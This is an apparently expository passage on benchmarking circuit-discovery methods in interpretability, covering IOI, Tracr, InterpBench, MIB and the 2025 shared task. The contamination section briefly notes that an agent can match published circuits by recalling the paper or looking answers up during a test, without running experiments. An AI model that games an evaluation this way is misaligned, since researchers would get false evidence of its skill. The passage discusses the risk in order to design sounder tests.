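Swapping heads can also mislead, because two heads that hardly affect the output will look interchangeable even if they do different things. Heads that do the same job in different layers may look different, since each has learned to read the residual stream at its own layer. The measure scores only the grouping, so an agent could group the name movers correctly, describe them wrongly and still get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems unsolved.

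### Tests whose answers the model hasn't read

Researchers in other fields have checked for *contamination*, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a direct recall test in which researchers gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged studies where the answer came close to the published value, and their results were largely robust. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) compares agents' results on papers from before and after each agent's training cutoff and finds no meaningful difference. One agent failed on 18.2 per cent of tasks in both periods.

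Contamination therefore doesn't spoil every test based on published work. But the agents in that second study had code and data they could use to compute a specific number, whereas a circuit explanation is a short description that a model can remember or guess. There are also too few well-studied circuits to compare those published before and after a cutoff.

Bai and colleagues check whether a second session of the same model, which can't see the first one's report, gets the same results. This can expose careless work. In the Acronyms replication, for example, the first session calculated a correlation on only 20 examples without saying so. The check protects less well against memorisation, because the second session has the same training data. Another agent therefore looks for signs that the replication drew on remembered information, but Haklay and colleagues found that such signs are easy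 to miss. More usefully, the approach examines the code and results as well as the conclusion, which revealed the −4.2 per cent.

Khan and colleagues left the two IOI tasks out of their benchmark because of memorisation. They also tested HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. The analysis of this circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong, although it had been the best of the four models at describing whole tasks on the benchmark. It tended to treat any signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it. This is a fairer test of discovery than asking about IOI again, but it covers only ten components in one circuit, and one of the researchers had co-written the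 original analysis.

A researcher can also choose questions that nobody has answered. Bai and colleagues set ten such questions, including how a model represents sarcasm. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies on questions from unpublished papers. The researchers read the agents' code and logs and found that the agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The opposite happened in the IOI replication, perhaps because the agents in the case studies had no famous conclusion to match, though two cases are too few to establish this.

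The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Most of them are not yet understood, and ARC says the field isn't close to fully understanding the set. ARC contrasts these networks with earlier work on tasks such as modular addition. An agent has little to recall about them, but there are also no reference answers, so someone has to test each explanation on the network itself.

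### Why fame reduces a reference's value

A match with a published circuit is evidence of skill only if an agent without the skill would be unlikely to match it. Suppose a capable agent gives the published role for 90 per cent of heads, and a poor one gets 30 per cent by guessing. The capable agent is then three times as likely to match on a given head. If the poor agent has read the paper and matches 85 per cent, a match is almost no evidence of skill. Every survey, tutorial and code library that repeats the IOI head list raises the poor agent's match rate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, says contamination affects tests of reproduction and discovery most, because their targets are published papers. It adds that an agent with web access can look up the answer during the test.

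An agent that has read the reference paper can repeat its findings without running any experiment. Errors in the paper make this problem worse, because an agent that repeats a mistaken label can outscore a better agent that tests it.

Familiarity with published findings affects agents much more than search algorithms, which have no memory of the literature (although the people who tune them do). Famous circuits are still useful for some tests. If an agent can't explain the IOI circuit even after reading about it, something is clearly wrong with the agent. IOI is also a good test of whether an agent that has already seen the expected result will report one that contradicts the paper.

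Researchers who want to test discovery need circuits that aren't in the agent's training data, and published circuits soon stop meeting that condition. The Llama-3-8B analysis dates from 2025, and models with later training cutoffs may have been trained on it.

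## Are networks with built-in mechanisms a better reference?

Researchers can avoid relying on published interpretations by compiling a chosen program into a network's weights or by training a network to follow it. But networks made this way differ from ordinary ones, and those trained to follow a program may not follow it exactly.

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, starts from a program in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Some RASP instructions work on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select positions and average what they contain, as an attention head does. This short program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x":

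1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns the first line into an MLP layer that works as a lookup table. It turns the other two lines into a single attention head that attends equally to the selected positions. The residual stream has 14 numbers per position: 12 encode the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing, because the architecture requires attention and MLP layers to alternate in pairs.

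A reader can follow this mechanism by watching two numbers change. Trained networks are much harder to read, partly because they seem to store many features in shared dimensions, whereas Tracr reserves separate dimensions for each variable in every layer. Attention heads in Tracr's networks either select a position or ignore it. RASP also can't express a component that makes one token somewhat more likely and another less likely, as the name movers and negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks often have more layers than they need and unusually large embeddings.

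These differences can make discovery too easy. In the example above, a method that just listed the components with non-zero weights would find the circuit but would be useless on GPT-2. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also point out that some methods might depend on features that real models have and compiled ones lack, so a good method could fail the test.

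To make the networks more realistic, the researchers trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream and left all other weights fixed. The network in the example still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy after compression, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original ones (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The original network stored each number's target position as a set of on-off entries, one per possible position, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single quantity. Even this limited training made the program an inexact description of the network.

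Friedman and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2023. They trained transformers under constraints that let researchers translate the finished network back into a program, according to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). The network learns its own algorithm, which researchers can still read exactly, but the method works only for this restricted kind of transformer.

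### Training a network to follow a program

InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, contains 86 small transformers. One follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit, and the other 85 follow RASP programs. The researchers generated 26 of these programs with GPT-4 and took the other 59 from the TracrBench collection. Its training method builds on *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022.

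In IIT, researchers assign each step of the program to a component of the network. They run both on a base input, replace the value of one step with its value on a second input, and make the same replacement in the assigned component. The loss penalises any difference between the two results:

IIT loss = difference(program with the step replaced, network with the assigned component replaced)

Suppose the base input is "x a c x" and the second input is "a x x a". The marks for the second input are 0, 1, 1, 0, and putting them into the program changes its output to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The network has to give the same four numbers when its MLP layer receives the corresponding replacement.

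This does not directly constrain the components that have no assigned step. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three components, only one of which has an assigned step. Suppose that component outputs 3x + 2 and the other two output x and −x, which cancel. The network passes every IIT test, but replacing the output of either unassigned component would change the answer.

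*Strict* IIT adds a second penalty to prevent this:

strictness loss = difference(correct output for the base input, network with a spare component replaced)

If the component that outputs x receives its value from another input, it no longer cancels −x, and the network incurs a loss. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed both kinds of test on all the validation data. They then measured how often replacing each component changed the output. In these networks and the IOI one, replacing a spare component never changed the output more than 9 per cent of the time, and for most spare components it had no measurable effect. With ordinary IIT, replacing some spare components had large effects.

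### Is the chosen algorithm the whole story?

The strictness loss only compares activations from different task inputs, so a spare component can add the same constant to every run without penalty. Zero ablation removes such constants. In one network, zeroing the median spare component changed 75 per cent of the outputs. The researchers say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Constants plausibly explain the result, since mean ablation preserves them and had almost no effect on spare components.

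The strictness loss replaces only one spare component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues ablated all the spare components together, accuracy fell sharply on some tasks, especially those with numerical answers. In the network that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, only 28.9 per cent of the outputs were then within 0.1 of the original, and 84.1 per cent were within 0.25. Errors of this size are large for a number between 0 and 1. The researchers attribute the drop to the narrow margin they allow for numerical answers and the unusual activations that result from so many ablations. Whatever the cause, a method that found exactly the labelled circuit could still get a poor faithfulness score.

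The labels can also include too much or give too little detail. One network's labelled circuit includes a component that had no measurable effect on the output when replaced, so a method would lose recall for omitting it. In the IOI network, the label assigns each step of the algorithm to an entire layer of four heads, without showing how those heads divide the work. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can pass the same causal tests, so passing them doesn't prove that the chosen algorithm is the only valid description.

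The built-in mechanism is therefore certain only for a compiled network. For InterpBench, there is strong evidence that the assigned components carry out their steps on the task's own inputs. No one has evidence this strong for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Realism, and how methods rank

Gupta and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that their networks resemble naturally trained ones. In their network for the fraction task, the weights in one MLP matrix are distributed much like those in an ordinary network trained on the same task, and very differently from those in the compiled network. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network for 11 tasks and measured accuracy after ablating what it rejected. The strict networks' results correlated better with the ordinary networks' than the compiled networks' results did.

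Both comparisons are fairly weak evidence, because networks with similar weight distributions can compute quite different things. The ordinary networks were also small and trained on a single task, so resembling them doesn't make a network similar to a language model.

Having many networks lets researchers test whether differences between methods are statistically significant. ACDC and EAP-IG did best on the 16 main networks, with no significant difference between them. A version of Subnetwork Probing that selects edges came a close third, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC clearly beat the version of Subnetwork Probing that selects nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from that version about 74 per cent of the time.

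However, the ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Subnetwork Probing and EAP both rely on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because the researchers trained them to perfect scores. EAP may therefore perform better on ordinary networks than these results suggest.

### Why not rely on people?

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have only a few hand-traced circuits to test methods on. Gupta and colleagues also say these circuits may be unreliable, because they don't fully reproduce the model's behaviour and nobody can confirm that they are correct. They replaced the output of each component of GPT-2 small on 10,000 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, and found that some components outside the published circuit affected the model's output more than some inside it.

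This comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the circuit was meant to include backup heads, which matter mainly when other heads fail. The first MLP layer is a better example. Replacing its output changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time, but the answer key that Conmy and colleagues used for ACDC doesn't include it. A method that correctly reported this layer would lose precision against that key.

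### MIB and scoring without an answer key

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that mostly avoids answer keys. Two of the four people behind InterpBench also worked on it. The benchmark uses four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The team chose the first two because they had been studied extensively and the other two because they had not. The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), Llama-3.1 (8 billion), and a small InterpBench-style network trained to follow a known IOI circuit.

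One track tests methods for finding circuits. For the four language models, it measures faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges upwards. The benchmark plots f against the share of edges and calculates two areas:

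- The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that favour the right answer strongly.
- The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model.

If f were 1.3 at every size, CPR would be 1.3 and CMD would be 0.3. Leaving out the negative name movers could therefore improve a method's CPR but worsen its CMD.

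Scoring by area avoids having to choose a single circuit size, but nine tenths of the area comes from circuits with more than 10 per cent of the edges. The published IOI circuit has about 3 per cent, so a method could choose the first 3 per cent of edges badly and still score well.

EAP-IG had the best average score on both measures. Several alternatives came close, including UGS, which learns which edges to keep. For the small network with the known circuit, the team instead measured the area under the ROC curve. The table compares some of those scores with CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2 small.

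| Method | Known circuit, ROC area (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP with another prompt's activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean activations | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can miss their combined effects. Using mean activations made EAP slightly better at finding the known circuit but much worse on GPT-2 small, where the evaluation itself patches in activations from another prompt. Across the ten methods with both scores, the correlation between the two rankings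 is about −0.1, or 0.3 without exact patching.

This counts against the claim by Gupta and colleagues that InterpBench is a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large language models. But the measures are different, and there is only one network with a known circuit, so this doesn't show that results never transfer.

### Looking for variables instead of circuits

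MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity. For example, someone adding 17 and 25 by hand carries a 1, but adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a method has found where a model stores the carry, copying the model's internal state at that location from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is usually how often the model's output changes as predicted. This track also includes a fifth task, about the countries, continents and languages of cities.

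The best method was *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns directions in the model's activations for which such predictions hold. It located the variable for the correct answer's position in Gemma-2 on the science questions with an average score of 76 per cent across layers, compared with 63 per cent for selecting individual neurons and 54 per cent for features from sparse autoencoders. Autoencoder features did no better than neurons on most of the other variables either, which is surprising given how widely researchers use them. Unlike autoencoders, DAS has the advantage of learning from the proposed algorithm.

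No method convincingly found the carry variable. Scores in Gemma-2 were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not contain one. Evaluating methods without an answer key therefore still requires a correct hypothesis, because a low score can mean that the method failed or that the proposed algorithm is wrong.

One of these hypotheses comes from the hand-worked IOI account. MIB doesn't score circuits against the 26 published heads, but for this track it tested methods only on the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues identified. It also adopts their finding that the repeated name and its position contribute separately to the logit difference. The best assignment of whole heads to the two signals put position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name in 8.10. Learned directions within the heads fitted better still. This supports part of the original account,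 although a search limited to four heads can't show whether others carry the same signals.

### Results from the 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several existing methods and raised the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A CPR of 2.43 means that, on average, the circuits separate the two answers more than twice as strongly as the full model does, so they poorly describe how strongly the model prefers the right name.

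Another team removed edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. This method got some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's score of about 0.13. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner". On IOI in GPT-2 small, the field's most familiar task, eight of the listed methods had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, so CMD now hardly distinguishes good methods from each other on that task.

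In the other track, one team improved on DAS by passing activations through non-linear functions. For the variable representing a city's country in Llama-3.1, the average score rose from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use. A method can then pass the causal test by computing the variable itself.

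### Realism or certainty?

Supporters of synthetic networks argue that researchers should keep making them more realistic, as with any other benchmark. Gupta and colleagues propose training each network to carry out many circuits and specifying mechanisms at a finer level than whole heads. Some researchers would also test methods on complex systems that people designed and fully documented, such as microprocessors. Researchers have already used known mechanisms to expose faults that they couldn't establish as clearly with a hand-worked circuit. For example, Geng and colleagues used InterpBench to show that faithfulness scores can be higher for the worse of two circuits, even when the right one is known.

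Sceptics reply that the more realistic such a network is, the harder it is to be certain how it works. If researchers train a network in the ordinary way, they can't be sure that it learned the expected algorithm. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, that algorithm and the training method may not be realistic. Most sceptics still think such networks are worth building, but they don't want researchers to treat a higher benchmark score as a substitute for carefully checking an explanation.

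The sceptics have the stronger case about what a good score proves, because built networks leave out some of the main causes of wrong interpretations. Strict training penalises contributions from spare components, which discourages the kind of backup that complicates the IOI circuit. Each InterpBench network does one task, so none has a component like head 10.7, which seemed specific to indirect objects until researchers looked at ordinary text. The designers also choose the concepts in advance, so nobody has to discover them, as researchers had to with the network that multiplies modulo 113, where the numbers make sense only when sorted by exponent.

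Synthetic networks are more useful for finding faults in methods, provided researchers check that a failure isn't caused by how the network was built. The tiny gradients in InterpBench, for example, may have been caused by how its networks were built. A method would have better support if it both recovered known circuits and found circuits that behave like GPT-2 small than if it did only one. MIB includes both tests, but the shared task's results don't include scores on the known circuit for any of the new methods.
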